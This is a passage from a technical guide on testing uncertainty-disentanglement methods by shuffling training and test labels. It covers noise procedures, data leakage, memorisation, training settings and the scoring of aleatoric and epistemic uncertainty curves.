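    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    order = rng.permutation(len(labels))
    picked = order[:int(round(s * len(labels)))]
    noisy = labels.copy()
    noisy[picked] = labels[rng.permutation(picked)]
    return noisy, picked, noisy != labels

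for s in np.linspace(0, 1, 11):
    y_train, picked_train, changed_train = shuffle_share(clean_train, s, seed=1)
    y_test, picked_test, changed_test = shuffle_share(clean_test, s, seed=2)
    # save all six arrays, train on (x_train, y_train), estimate on x_test
```

The seed stays the same as s grows, so the samples picked at 10% are also among those picked at 20%. This reduces random differences between neighbouring points on the curve.

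In NumPy, `rng.shuffle(labels[picked])` shuffles a temporary copy and leaves the original labels unchanged, without raising an error. The model then trains on clean data at every noise level, and both estimates stay flat. Checking the saved flags catches this mistake, because none of them will be set.

### What separate shuffling protects

De Jong and colleagues give two reasons for shuffling the training and test labels separately: it introduces no leakage and keeps the class balance the same. Both are true, but pooling the labels does little harm on a large balanced dataset.

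Suppose someone permutes all 60,000 CIFAR-10 labels together, across the 50,000 training images and the 10,000 test images. A label that moves from a training image to a test image carries no information about its new image, because it came from an unrelated picture. But the class counts in each set change. At s = 1, each class has 1,000 test labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 27. Because each class's total is fixed, the most common class in the training set is the rarest in the test set. A model that always predicts that class would get about 9.6% test accuracy instead of 10%.

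The drift is larger on small datasets. With 180 samples in three equal classes and 36 of them in the test set, each class has 12 test labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The same constant prediction then scores roughly 26% instead of 33%, which could make the model look worse than chance.

Pooling also causes problems when the two sets have different class balances. If 8,000 training samples are split 50/50 between two classes and 2,000 test samples are split 90/10, the pooled labels are split 58/42. At s = 0.5, the test labels then become 74/26, and accuracy would change partly because the test set has a different mix of labels.

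Letting the same image appear in both the training and test sets is much worse. For example, a script might append relabeled copies of samples to the dataset instead of overwriting their labels, and then make a random 80/20 split. About 80% of the copied images in the test set would have their other copy in the training set. The model may have memorised those images, and its estimates for them would measure uncertainty on familiar inputs. Splitting the dataset before relabeling prevents this.

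### How many labels really change

As in the earlier example with ten animals, some of the picked samples get their old label back. With K balanced classes this happens with probability 1/K, so the share of labels that really change is

s(1 − 1/K)

With ten classes at s = 0.5, 45% of the labels change, the original class keeps probability 0.55, and each of the other nine has 0.05. The entropy of those probabilities is

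−0.55 ln 0.55 − 9 × 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.33 + 1.35 ≈ 1.68 nats

A model can reach at most 55% accuracy on the shuffled test labels, by always predicting the original class. The table assumes ten balanced classes and original labels that are all certain and correct.

| Shuffle rate s | Labels that really change | Best accuracy on shuffled labels | Label entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
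| 0.1 | 9% | 91% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 82% | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 73% | 1.18 |
| 0.4 | 36% | 64% | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 55% | 1.68 |
| 0.6 | 54% | 46% | 1.88 |
| 0.7 | 63% | 37% | 2.04 |
| 0.8 | 72% | 28% | 2.17 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 19% | 2.27 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 2.30 |

The second column gives a quick check on the code. In a training set of 50,000, shuffling half the labels should change about 22,500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 50. A count of 25,000 means the script forces every selected label to change, which is a different kind of noise.

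In the last two columns, best accuracy falls in a straight line, while entropy rises steeply and then levels off. The first 10% of shuffling adds 0.50 nats of entropy, and the last 10% adds less than 0.04. A perfect AU estimate would follow the same curve as entropy, so a flattening estimate doesn't necessarily mean the estimator has stopped working.

### Permuting compared with other kinds of noise

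Papers use "50% label noise" for several different procedures. Toure and Stephens replace 10% to 50% of the training labels with classes drawn uniformly at random. On balanced data this is nearly the same as permuting the labels. In a ten-class task, both methods give a tenth of the selected samples their old label back. The only difference is that random replacement changes the class counts slightly, by about 1% for a class of 5,000 labels when half the labels are replaced. Their noise levels on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes) therefore match those of de Jong and colleagues.

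The procedures give different results on unbalanced data. For example, if a dataset has 900 samples in class A and 100 in class B, a random half contains about 450 As and 50 Bs.

If the tester permutes the picked labels, 10% of the picked As become B and 90% of the picked Bs become A. This changes 45 labels in each direction, 9% of the dataset in total, so the class counts stay at 900 As and 100 Bs. If the tester instead replaces each picked label with A or B at random, half of the picked labels in each class change. This changes 225 As and 25 Bs, 25% of the dataset in total, and leaves 700 As and 300 Bs.

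Another option is to change every selected label to a different class. With two classes, flipping 50% of the labels destroys all the information in them. Above 50% the labels become informative again, and at 100% every label is reversed, so a network can learn the reversed rule without any noise. With ten classes, label entropy peaks at a flip rate of 90% and then falls slightly. Dividing the flip rate by 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes, gives the equivalent shuffle rate for a study that permutes labels on balanced data. For example, with ten classes, a flip rate of 45% corresponds to a shuffle rate of 50%.

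| Noise at a nominal 50% | Labels changed, ten balanced classes | Labels changed, 90/10 split | Class balance afterwards, 90/10 split | Average label entropy, 90/10 split (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permute among picked samples | 45% | 9% | 90/10 | 0.25 |
| Replace with a uniform random class | 45% | 25% | 70/30 | 0.56 |
| Force to a different class | 50% | 50% | 50/50 | 0.69 |

Permuting the labels of unbalanced data spreads the noise very unevenly between classes. In the 90/10 example, only 5% of the As get the wrong label, compared with 45% of the Bs. Above a shuffle rate of about 0.56, most images of class B have the label A, so the best prediction for every image is A. The argument that EU should stay flat then no longer applies, because it requires the best prediction rule to stay the same. Replacing labels uniformly avoids this problem, since a B keeps its label more often than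 not at every rate below 100%, but it changes the class balance.

Neither procedure is neutral on unbalanced data. If there is enough data, the cleanest solution is to draw a balanced subset before starting. Otherwise, it seems best to permute the labels and stop well below a rate of 1/(1 + π_max − π_min), where the rule changes. Here π_max and π_min are the shares of the largest and smallest classes.

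A tester can also swap labels only within chosen pairs of classes, as in the genomics simulation described earlier. Suppose cats and dogs are two of ten balanced classes, and the tester shuffles half the labels within that pair. A quarter of the cats are then labeled as dogs, and a quarter of the dogs as cats. This gives those two classes a label entropy of 0.56 nats and leaves the other eight at zero. The average over the whole test set is only 0.11 nats, so the tester needs to plot a separate curve for each class.

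Unlike shuffling all the labels, pair noise can rule out the limit on total uncertainty as the reason an EU estimate falls. The label entropy of a cat or a dog is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, well below the ten-class limit of 2.30 nats. If the EU estimate from the entropy split falls under pair noise and the AU estimate is about right, the limit can't be the cause. But the unshuffled classes aren't perfect controls, because all ten classes share the network's features.

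### Clean or noisy test labels

De Jong and colleagues shuffle the test labels too, in both the 2024 version and the 2025 revision of their paper, while Toure and Stephens leave them unshuffled. This difference doesn't affect the uncertainty curves, because the model computes u_a and u_e from the test inputs alone. It doesn't affect Toure and Stephens's score either, because they build it entirely from averages of the two estimates.

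Accuracy does depend on them. Suppose a model predicts the original class correctly for a share a of the test images. In the unshuffled part of a balanced test set it's right with probability a, and in the shuffled part it matches the label by luck, with probability 1/K. Its expected accuracy on the shuffled labels is therefore

(1 − s)a + s/K

If a ten-class model keeps 80% accuracy on the clean labels, its accuracy on the noisy labels still falls linearly as the tester shuffles more of them. It scores 45% when half the labels are shuffled, 24% when 80% are shuffled and 10% when all are shuffled.

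In the 2026 version's appendix on choosing the noise levels, de Jong and colleagues describe the relationship between label noise and accuracy as fairly linear. Shuffled test labels would produce that pattern. With clean test labels, a model trained on plenty of data should keep most of its accuracy as s rises, then lose it quickly near s = 1. So the 2026 results very probably use shuffled test labels as well. Anyone reproducing their scores should confirm this in the code before comparing numbers, because the score uses accuracy as a stand-in for true AU.

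The best practice is to keep both the clean and the shuffled test labels and report accuracy on each, since the same predictions can be used for both. Accuracy on clean labels measures how well the model has recovered the original rule. If it drops sharply, true EU about that rule has probably gone up, and a rise in u_e may be correct. Accuracy on shuffled labels also reflects the randomness the tester added.

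Calibration compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, so it should be measured on the shuffled labels. At s = 0.5 on ten classes, an ideal model gives the original class a probability of 0.55. That class matches the shuffled label 55% of the time, so the model is well calibrated. If it were scored on clean labels, it would be right every time and look badly underconfident, even though it has learned the noisy data perfectly.

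The validation set (data used to choose settings such as when to stop training) should also have shuffled labels, at the same rate as the training set. The tester should split off the validation samples before shuffling and permute their labels separately. Some testers rescale a network's logits until its confidence matches its accuracy on validation data. If the validation labels were clean, this rescaling would push the correct 0.55 towards 1 and erase most of the AU that the test is supposed to detect. The tester shouldn't use the test labels to choose anything.

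### Near-duplicate images

An official split doesn't guarantee that the test images are new to the model. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that about 800 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are near-duplicates of other images in the dataset. An earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), counts two images as near-duplicates only if they show the same object in the same pose. Most classifiers in that earlier study were 99% to 100% accurate on those 800 images. For Fashion-MNIST, *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of the test images because they were too similar to training images.

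These duplicates have little effect on ordinary accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports a drop of only 0.6% on CIFAR-10 after the duplicates are removed. On Fashion-MNIST, one simple linear classifier's accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.820.

Test images that have a twin in the training set may matter more once the training labels are noisy. A network that has memorised a training image's wrong label may confidently give the same label to its twin in the test set. At s = 0.5, about 45% of the training twins have a wrong label, so this could affect 3.6% of CIFAR-10 test images. The members of an ensemble may all have memorised the same wrong label, in which case both AU and EU will be close to zero for those images.

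Duplicates have a limited effect on the averages and can't turn a rising AU curve into a flat one. If a perfect estimator averaged 1.68 nats of AU at s = 0.5, and its estimate dropped to zero on the 8% of images with duplicates, the average would fall to 1.54. But the error grows with the noise, because the correct AU for these images is already close to zero at s = 0, and duplicates also lower the EU estimate. They could therefore cause part of a small downward slope in EU on CIFAR-10.

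The duplicates are easy to remove. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) provides ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100, which keep the original CIFAR training sets but replace every duplicate found in the test sets. The replacements come from the same source collection as CIFAR, and a person compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the existing data before accepting it. A tester can also recompute the averages without the duplicates, which requires no retraining.

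### Label errors at "0% noise"

As de Jong and colleagues point out, a dataset with 0% shuffled labels may still contain wrong ones. Suppose 5% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are already wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. The label entropy at s = 0 is then 0.31 nats instead of zero. At s = 0.5 it is 1.74 nats, only slightly more than the 1.68 for a clean dataset, and at s = 1 there is no difference. The existing errors raise the start of the AU curve much more than the rest, so the curve rises less overall.

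De Jong and colleagues saw something like this with brain recordings of people imagining one of four movements. The AU estimate was already high before they shuffled any labels, and it rose consistently but by less than on the image datasets. A tester who looked only at the size of the rise might conclude that the estimator was less sensitive to noise, when the task had been noisy from the start. Any score that divides by the estimate at s = 0 is especially affected by this initial noise.

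It therefore helps to start with a dataset that has little noise of its own. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, say that the standard versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lack significant aleatoric uncertainty, so they made noisier versions by randomly shuffling some labels. They then used the uncertainty estimates to detect misclassified images, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On clean CIFAR-10, the aleatoric and epistemic measures did about equally well, scoring 94.5 and 94.7. On the noisy version they scored 81 and 74, so the difference between them was hard to see until the data had enough noise.

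If a dataset has known errors, the tester can correct them before starting, or at least those in the test labels. Otherwise it's better to plot the "0%" point as an unknown amount of noise than as zero. The saved flags also record only whether a label differs from the one in the original file, which isn't always the true one.

### Several samples from one person

Medical datasets often contain several images or recordings of the same patient. If these are divided between the training and test sets, they act as near-duplicates, and the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease. Such datasets should therefore be split by patient. Toure and Stephens do this in a separate experiment on diabetic eye disease, where they pooled 39,970 retinal photographs and made sure no patient appeared in more than one set.

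After splitting the data by patient, a tester still has to decide how to shuffle the labels. In the brain-recording dataset, each recording has its own label, the movement the person was imagining, so a tester can shuffle the labels across individual recordings. De Jong and colleagues train and evaluate a separate model for each of the nine people in that dataset.

All of a patient's scans share one diagnosis. If a patient has ten scans and the tester permutes labels among individual scans at s = 0.5, with two equally common diagnoses, each scan gets the wrong diagnosis with probability 0.25. Only about 2% of such patients get the wrong diagnosis on most of their scans, so a network that recognises patients can recover most of the original diagnoses by averaging over each patient's scans. Real errors in diagnosis would usually affect all of a patient's scans. To imitate them, the tester should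 permute diagnoses among patients and give all of a patient's scans the same new label. There are then only as many independent labels as patients, which may be few, so the results will vary more between noise seeds.

### One noisy label set for the whole ensemble

All members of an ensemble must train on the same shuffled labels. The 20 members that Kotelevskii and Panov use differ only through randomness in initialisation and training. It's easy to break this rule by accident, for example by shuffling the labels inside the training function with each member's own seed.

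The mistake has two consequences. First, the ensemble as a whole gets information that no single noisy dataset contains. With ten members at s = 0.5 on a ten-class task, each training image has ten separately drawn labels, and the original class appears more often than any other for about 95% of the images. Averaging the members' predictions therefore removes much of the noise that the tester wanted to study.

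The other problem with giving each member its own label set is that the added noise shows up as EU. As an extreme case, suppose every member memorises its training labels and is given an input nearly identical to one of the training images. With a shared label set, all members predict the same label, so the entropy split gives zero for both AU and EU. With separate label sets, the members confidently predict different labels. In a large ensemble at s = 0.5, the average prediction has an entropy of 1.68 nats, while each member's own prediction has zero entropy. The split then assigns all 1.68 nats to EU and none to AU, although the disagreement comes entirely from label noise. Real networks memorise less than this, but the error is in the same direction, and it would make a reasonable estimator fail the test.

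MC-Dropout and the other methods that train a single network can run into a similar problem if the data loader reshuffles the labels in every epoch (one pass through the training set). Over 100 epochs, the network would receive 100 separately drawn labels for each image. It could then learn the label probabilities almost directly, which is much easier than learning from one fixed noisy label per image.

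Both problems disappear if the tester draws the noisy labels once for each noise level, saves them to a file, and uses that file for every member and every epoch. The tester should draw new noise when repeating the whole experiment. In the 2026 version, De Jong and colleagues repeat their experiment five times with different seeds for the noise and for training. They find little variation between runs on the large image datasets but more on the small ones.

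## Training the models at each noise level

After saving the noisy labels, the tester trains a new model at each noise level. The training settings can create the expected pattern or hide it. A network that memorises shuffled labels may produce low estimates of aleatoric uncertainty (AU) on very noisy data, and one that has learned too little may produce high AU estimates on clean data.

Training accuracy, measured against the shuffled labels, distinguishes these cases. A ten-class model that has learned only the original rule has an accuracy of 1 − 0.9s, or 55% at s = 0.5. If accuracy is much higher, the network has memorised individual wrong labels, and if it is much lower, the network hasn't learned the rule.

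### Memorised labels

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit training sets with random labels, and Arpit and colleagues found that networks tend to learn the general pattern before they memorise the wrong labels. Memorising may come later because it requires a larger change to the network. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a result that the weights have to move far from their random starting values to overfit noisy labels.

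In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST for 200 epochs, after changing 20% to 80% of the labels to a different class. After five epochs, training accuracy was almost exactly the share of unchanged labels, so the network had learned the digits but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. It began to memorise the wrong labels around epoch 10 to 12, had memorised half of them by about epoch 20, and had memorised at least 96% by the end.

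| Labels changed | Training accuracy, epoch 5 | Training accuracy, epoch 200 | Best clean test accuracy | Clean test accuracy, epoch 200 | Mean entropy on training images, epoch 200 (nats) | Entropy of the noisy labels (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.790 | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.855 | at most 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 40% | 0.591 | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.659 | at most 0.03 | 1.55 |
| 60% | 0.393 | 0.979 | 0.948 | 0.430 | at most 0.06 | 1.99 |
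| 80% | 0.200 | 0.963 | 0.863 | 0.200 | at most 0.13 | 2.26 |

The last two columns contain calculated values. Baygorrea and Gomes report the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The entropy of the average prediction can't exceed ln 10, so subtracting the reported difference from ln 10 gives an upper limit on the average entropy. For a single network, that average entropy is the AU estimate. With 80% of the labels changed, it was at most 0.13 nats on the training images, while the correct value was 2.26.

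The estimate may be higher on test images, but the damage clearly extends to them. A model that copied the label of one similar training image would score 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% on clean test labels, and the network's final accuracy was close to those figures. Baygorrea and Gomes trained single networks, so their runs give no EU estimate.

A toy ensemble shows what would probably happen to EU. Suppose half of the labels in a ten-class task are shuffled, and each member of a large ensemble copies the label of one similar training image, with no two members using the same image. Each member gives a probability of 0.91 to the class it picks and 0.01 to each of the others. Members pick the original class 55% of the time.

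- Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.50 nats, so AU is 0.50.
- The average prediction gives 0.505 to the original class and 0.055 to each other class, an entropy of 1.78 nats.
- EU is the difference, 1.28 nats.

An ensemble that had learned the label probabilities would have about 1.68 nats of AU and almost no EU. Memorisation leaves the total nearly unchanged but moves most of it from AU to EU. The members disagree because each has fitted the noise differently, not because the training set is smaller.

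Large image networks can also memorise corrupted labels. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), a ResNet18 (a common image network with about 11 million weights) reached nearly 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with corrupted labels, while its accuracy on clean test labels fell.

A published accuracy curve can help rule out heavy memorisation. If clean accuracy falls to 1 − 0.9s because the model copies noisy labels, its accuracy on shuffled test labels is (1 − s)(1 − 0.9s) + s/10. At s = 0.5 this is about 33%, well below the 55% halfway along a straight line from 100% to 10%. The fairly linear relationship that de Jong and colleagues describe therefore suggests that their networks didn't memorise labels this heavily.

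### Underfitting

Underfitting causes the opposite error, making AU too high. Suppose ten ensemble members have trained too briefly on clean labels, and each gives 0.46 to the correct class and 0.06 to each of the other nine. They agree, so EU is zero. AU is 1.88 nats, the same as for a perfect model when 60% of the labels are shuffled. The AU curve therefore starts so high that it has little room to rise as labels are shuffled.

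In the latest version of their paper, *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) trained a network on Two Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. When they reduced the number of samples but kept training for 100 epochs, the network learned a simpler decision boundary and predicted more aleatoric uncertainty. A smaller dataset gives fewer weight updates per epoch, so they now increase the number of epochs in proportion. The shuffling test doesn't need this correction because the number of samples stays the same.

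*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) explains why the EU estimate misses the problem. It defines true EU as the spread of the functions that remain plausible given the data, plus a term for how far the model's prediction is from the average of those functions. Sampling methods measure only the spread. If all the draws are too simple in the same way, they give similar wrong predictions, and the methods miss the second term. In tests on 13 partly synthetic regression datasets, estimates from most of the 17 methods followed the spread more closely than true EU.

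| State of the model | Training accuracy on shuffled labels | Accuracy on clean test labels | AU curve | EU curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the rule | Close to 1 − 0.9s | High until s is near 1 | Follows the label entropy | Roughly flat |
| Has memorised labels | Close to 100% at every s | Falls steadily | Too low | Tends to rise with s |
| Underfits | Below 1 − 0.9s | Low even at s = 0 | Starts too high, rises little | Low and possibly flat |

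An underfitted model can therefore pass the EU half of the test for the wrong reason.

### Early stopping

Using early stopping to prevent memorisation would make the length of training depend on the noise, because early stopping ends training when performance on validation data stops improving. The MNIST network reached its best clean test accuracy after about 109 epochs on clean labels and after three to six epochs on noisy ones. Stopping at those points would give the s = 0 model at least 19 times as much training as the others. If EU then changed between noise levels, the tester couldn't tell whether noise or training length caused the change.

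Training every model for the same fixed length can also distort comparisons between methods. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) compares ordinary training with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, on CIFAR-10 with 25% label noise. Mixup's error on clean labels was 1.8 percentage points lower after 60 epochs and 7.2 points lower after 180. When validation data determined the length of each run, the difference was 1.9 points. Most of the apparent gain at 180 epochs came from training the ordinary network past its best point. Comparing a plain ensemble with MC-Dropout at one fixed length could mislead in the same way.

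Researchers disagree about how much stopping early helps. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) proposes that it does not improve test performance for large, well-performing image networks, even under heavy label noise, whereas existing theory for shallow networks favours stopping. Even if the proposal is right, a network can keep choosing the right class while giving it far too much probability, which is enough to spoil the AU estimate.

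De Jong and colleagues train for a fixed number of epochs. They mention leaving out early stopping only for ImageNet-1k (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), where early stopping caused underfitting. It is probably safest to train for a fixed number of epochs, save the network at several points, and compute both estimates at each, which needs no extra training. If the EU curve is flat at epoch 20 and steep at epoch 100, memorisation is the likely cause.

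### What the loss assumes about noise

A classifier normally minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed label. In Bayesian terms, it uses a *softmax likelihood*. This likelihood has no setting for how unreliable the labels are, whereas in regression the user can set a noise variance for the measurements.

*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) shows why this matters with an example in which a few points of one class lie among points of another. If those points are mislabeled, the decision boundary should ignore them, and if the labels are correct, it should bend around them. A Bayesian neural network with the same prior and data gives the same answer in both cases, so it must do badly in at least one.

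They also work out what a single label is worth. If every set of class probabilities is equally likely beforehand and the network treats each image separately, it should give the observed label an average probability of 2/(K + 1). With ten classes that is only 18%. A common adjustment, *tempering*, raises the likelihood to the power 1/T, which counts each label 1/T times. The average probability becomes

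(1 + 1/T) / (K + 1/T)

The last column of the table gives the shuffle rate at which an observed label would really deserve that probability.

| Temperature T | Probability of the observed label, ten classes | Matching shuffle rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tempering) | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

Real networks share weights between images, so their confidence will differ from these values. But when Kapoor and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with varying amounts of label noise and tried eight temperatures from 0.00001 to 10, the best temperature still changed with the noise level.

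Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that the usual priors for Bayesian networks greatly overstate label noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where a second person would nearly always choose the same label. A Bayesian network's AU curve may therefore start too high. Ordinary ensembles often fit every training label exactly, which amounts to assuming that the labels have no noise. This assumption suits s = 0 but is badly wrong at s = 0.5, so an ensemble's AU curve may stay too low as s increases.

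This objection has limits, because in the earlier example of a region with 100 labels, the learner inferred the noise level from the labels themselves. The built-in assumption matters most when the network can treat each image as a separate region, which is also when it can memorise.

Retuning the temperature T at every noise level would give each model a suitable assumption about label noise, but it would also undermine the test. Lowering T reduces the assumed noise and narrows the posterior, so retuning would itself change the epistemic uncertainty estimate. It seems better to keep T fixed and report it. A tester who does retune should choose T on shuffled validation labels, never from the known shuffle rate.

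Data augmentation, which shows the network randomly flipped or cropped versions of each image, has a similar effect. Kapoor and colleagues show that if an image has K unrelated versions, each version counts as only 1/K of a label, as if T had been raised to K. This makes the network less confident for reasons unrelated to shuffling, so the augmentation should be the same at every noise level.

According to Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*, softmax cross-entropy is equivalent to adding the same kind of random noise to the class scores of every input, while Gaussian logits let the noise vary between inputs. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by leaving four classes clean and corrupting the other six at rates from 10% to 60%. Shuffling labels evenly across all classes doesn't test how well a method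 handles such variation, so it may understate the benefit of Gaussian logits. Noise confined to a few classes is a fairer test.

### Dropout rate

De Jong and colleagues varied the dropout rate of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.9. They applied dropout after every convolutional layer and used the entropy split to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They scored each rate three times with their Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE), for which 0 is ideal. The score was best at a rate of 0.6. Accuracy hardly changed up to 0.5 and fell at higher rates, so they suggest 0.5 as a compromise for this network.

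The sweep doesn't show why a dropout rate of 0.6 was best. Dropout makes memorising harder, but it also sets how much the draws differ, and either effect could have improved the score. De Jong and colleagues warn that the best rate will differ for other models and datasets. Anyone who picks a rate by its UDE should also report the score on a fresh run, since the best of nine noisy scores tends to look better than it is.

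### Settings and cost

De Jong and colleagues used these settings for their main CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST experiments:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | Three convolutional layers of 64 filters, then a fully connected layer of 64 units |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.001, batches of 128 |
| Epochs | 100, or 500 for Flipout |
| Draws per image | 50 passes for MC-Dropout and MC-DropConnect, 10 members for ensembles |
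| Drop probability | 0.3 |
| Noise levels | 11, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 |
| Repeats | 5, with new seeds |

Fewer draws give a lower EU estimate on average. MI is roughly proportional to the variance of the draws, by the approximation of Toure and Stephens, and the variance of M draws around their own mean is on average 1 − 1/M times the true variance. EU is therefore about 2% too low with 50 passes, 10% with ten members and 33% with three. This bias is harmless if the number of draws is the same at every noise level, but it makes the heights of EU curves from different methods hard to compare.

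The shuffling test takes 55 trainings, or 550 networks for a ten-member ensemble. UDE also needs seven dataset sizes, for 18 settings in total. De Jong and colleagues give the total as 54 trainings, which corresponds to three repeats; five repeats would take 90. The settings with 0% noise and 100% of the data are the same, so training them only once saves a few runs. In De Jong and colleagues' experiments, each method except ensembles took about a day to run across all four datasets on two RTX 3090 graphics cards.

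They also tested using fewer levels per experiment to reduce compute, with three-member ResNet18 ensembles on CIFAR-10. With at least four levels, UDE stayed within about 0.05 of its ten-level value. Two or three levels weren't enough to tell methods apart. For ImageNet-1k they used noise levels of 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%, four dataset sizes and a single run, because results had varied little between runs on large datasets. For small datasets they recommend ten runs.

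Four noise levels are enough for a rough score but give only weak evidence about whether a curve is flat. If EU is flat and varies only because of random Gaussian errors, its correlation with accuracy over four levels is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The average absolute correlation is then 0.5, compared with 0.26 over eleven levels. An error of 0.05 can also change how methods rank. On CIFAR-10 with the entropy split, three of the four methods had UDE scores within 0.04 of one another.

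### A checklist for one CIFAR-10 run

1. Set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation, and save the shuffled labels for all eleven levels.
2. Write down the network, optimiser, number of epochs, dropout rate, temperature, augmentation and number of draws. Train from scratch, because pretrained networks give different results.
3. Train pilot models at s = 0 and s = 0.5. If training accuracy at s = 0.5 is far above 55%, use a smaller network, more regularisation or fewer epochs. If accuracy at s = 0 is poor, train for longer. Then fix the settings for every level.
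4. Train all eleven levels with five seeds each, and save the network at epochs 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.
5. At each saved point, log training accuracy on the shuffled labels with dropout and augmentation off, loss on the shuffled validation labels, and test accuracy on both clean and shuffled labels.
6. Among the training images whose labels changed, log the share predicted with the wrong label (memorised) and with the original one (retained). A model with 70% clean accuracy will match about 3% of the wrong labels by accident.
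7. Save every draw's class probabilities for every test image. Fifty draws for 10,000 images take about 20 MB, and the tester can apply other formulas to them later. For Gaussian logits, save the means and variances.

Before looking at the EU curve, check the following:

- Accuracy on shuffled test labels should be about 10% at s = 1, and at no level should it be more than about half a percentage point above 1 − 0.9s. A higher value points to a leak between the training and test sets.
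- Training accuracy should be close to 1 − 0.9s at moderate noise, and the memorised share should be small.
- AU at s = 0.5 should be near 1.68 nats, or somewhat higher if the model also finds the clean task hard.
- The draws for one image should differ. In PyTorch, evaluation mode switches dropout off, so all 50 passes become identical and the entropy split returns an EU of zero at every noise level, a perfectly flat line.
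- EU should be able to move. Train one model on 5% of the clean data for 20 times as many epochs, and check that its EU is clearly higher. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) shows why this is worth the trouble: the ensemble members, networks for graph-structured data, made nearly the same predictions even on shifted inputs where their errors grew. An ensemble like that could produce a flat EU curve under label noise simply because its members hardly ever disagree.

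## Scoring the curves

After the last training run, the tester has the average AU estimate, EU estimate and accuracy at each noise level. Two published scores each reduce these curves to a single number, and one score can be good while the other is bad for the same model. De Jong and colleagues measure whether the estimates and accuracy change together. Toure and Stephens leave accuracy out and measure the percentage rise in EU for each one percent rise in AU.

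### Accuracy as a stand-in for true uncertainty

Since the true uncertainties are unknown, de Jong and colleagues compare the estimates with negative accuracy (accuracy multiplied by -1), which rises as the model gets worse. A model makes errors both because the labels are noisy and because it hasn't learned the rule perfectly. Any change in accuracy should come from AU if the tester changes only the noise, and from EU if the tester changes only the amount of data. Negative accuracy therefore represents true AU in the noise experiment and true EU in the data experiment.

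For label noise this works well as long as the model keeps finding the original classes, because accuracy on shuffled test labels then falls linearly. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) gives some independent support. It calculates a range of attainable accuracies from the dataset, without training a model. When 20% of the MNIST labels were changed to a different class, this range dropped by nearly the same amount as the accuracy of trained networks. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, the range was already noticeably below 100% with the original labels, so accuracy there reflects some ambiguity that the tester didn't add.

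The stand-in fails if the noise also makes the rule harder to learn. Accuracy then falls both because the labels are noisier and because the model has learned the rule less well. A correct epistemic uncertainty (EU) estimate rises in this case, but it gets a lower score for rising as accuracy falls.

It also fails on clean test labels. Suppose a ten-class model always predicts the original class until the labels are completely random. Its accuracy on clean labels is 100% at every level from 0% to 90% noise and 10% at 100% noise. Even a perfect AU estimate has a correlation of only 0.35 with that curve. Without the 100% level, accuracy is constant, so the correlation is undefined.

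### The dataset-size experiment

De Jong and colleagues base half of their score on the shuffling test and half on a companion experiment that shrinks the training set but leaves the labels unchanged. As the training set shrinks, EU should rise because the model has less data to learn from, and AU should stay flat because the labels are no noisier than before.

De Jong and colleagues train on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, sampling each class separately to keep the class balance. On CIFAR-10 the smallest subset has 500 images, 50 per class. They train for more epochs on smaller subsets to prevent the underfitting described earlier. A model that trains for 100 epochs on the full data trains for 400 on a quarter of it and 10,000 on 1%.

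They recommend checking that accuracy changes over the chosen sizes, and using smaller subsets if it doesn't. Spacing the sizes logarithmically can help, because accuracy tends to follow a power law in the amount of data. If training uses early stopping, the validation set should stay at full size, since a small one gives noisy readings that may end training too soon.

*JUCAL* reports a similar check on six datasets. As the training set grew, the EU estimate fell on all six for one version of its ensemble and on five for another, while the AU estimate usually showed no systematic tendency to fall. The EU result fits the expectation. The AU result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an AU estimate that rises with more data also shows no tendency to fall, and de Jong and colleagues found that error in many of their models.

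### Uncertainty Disentanglement Error

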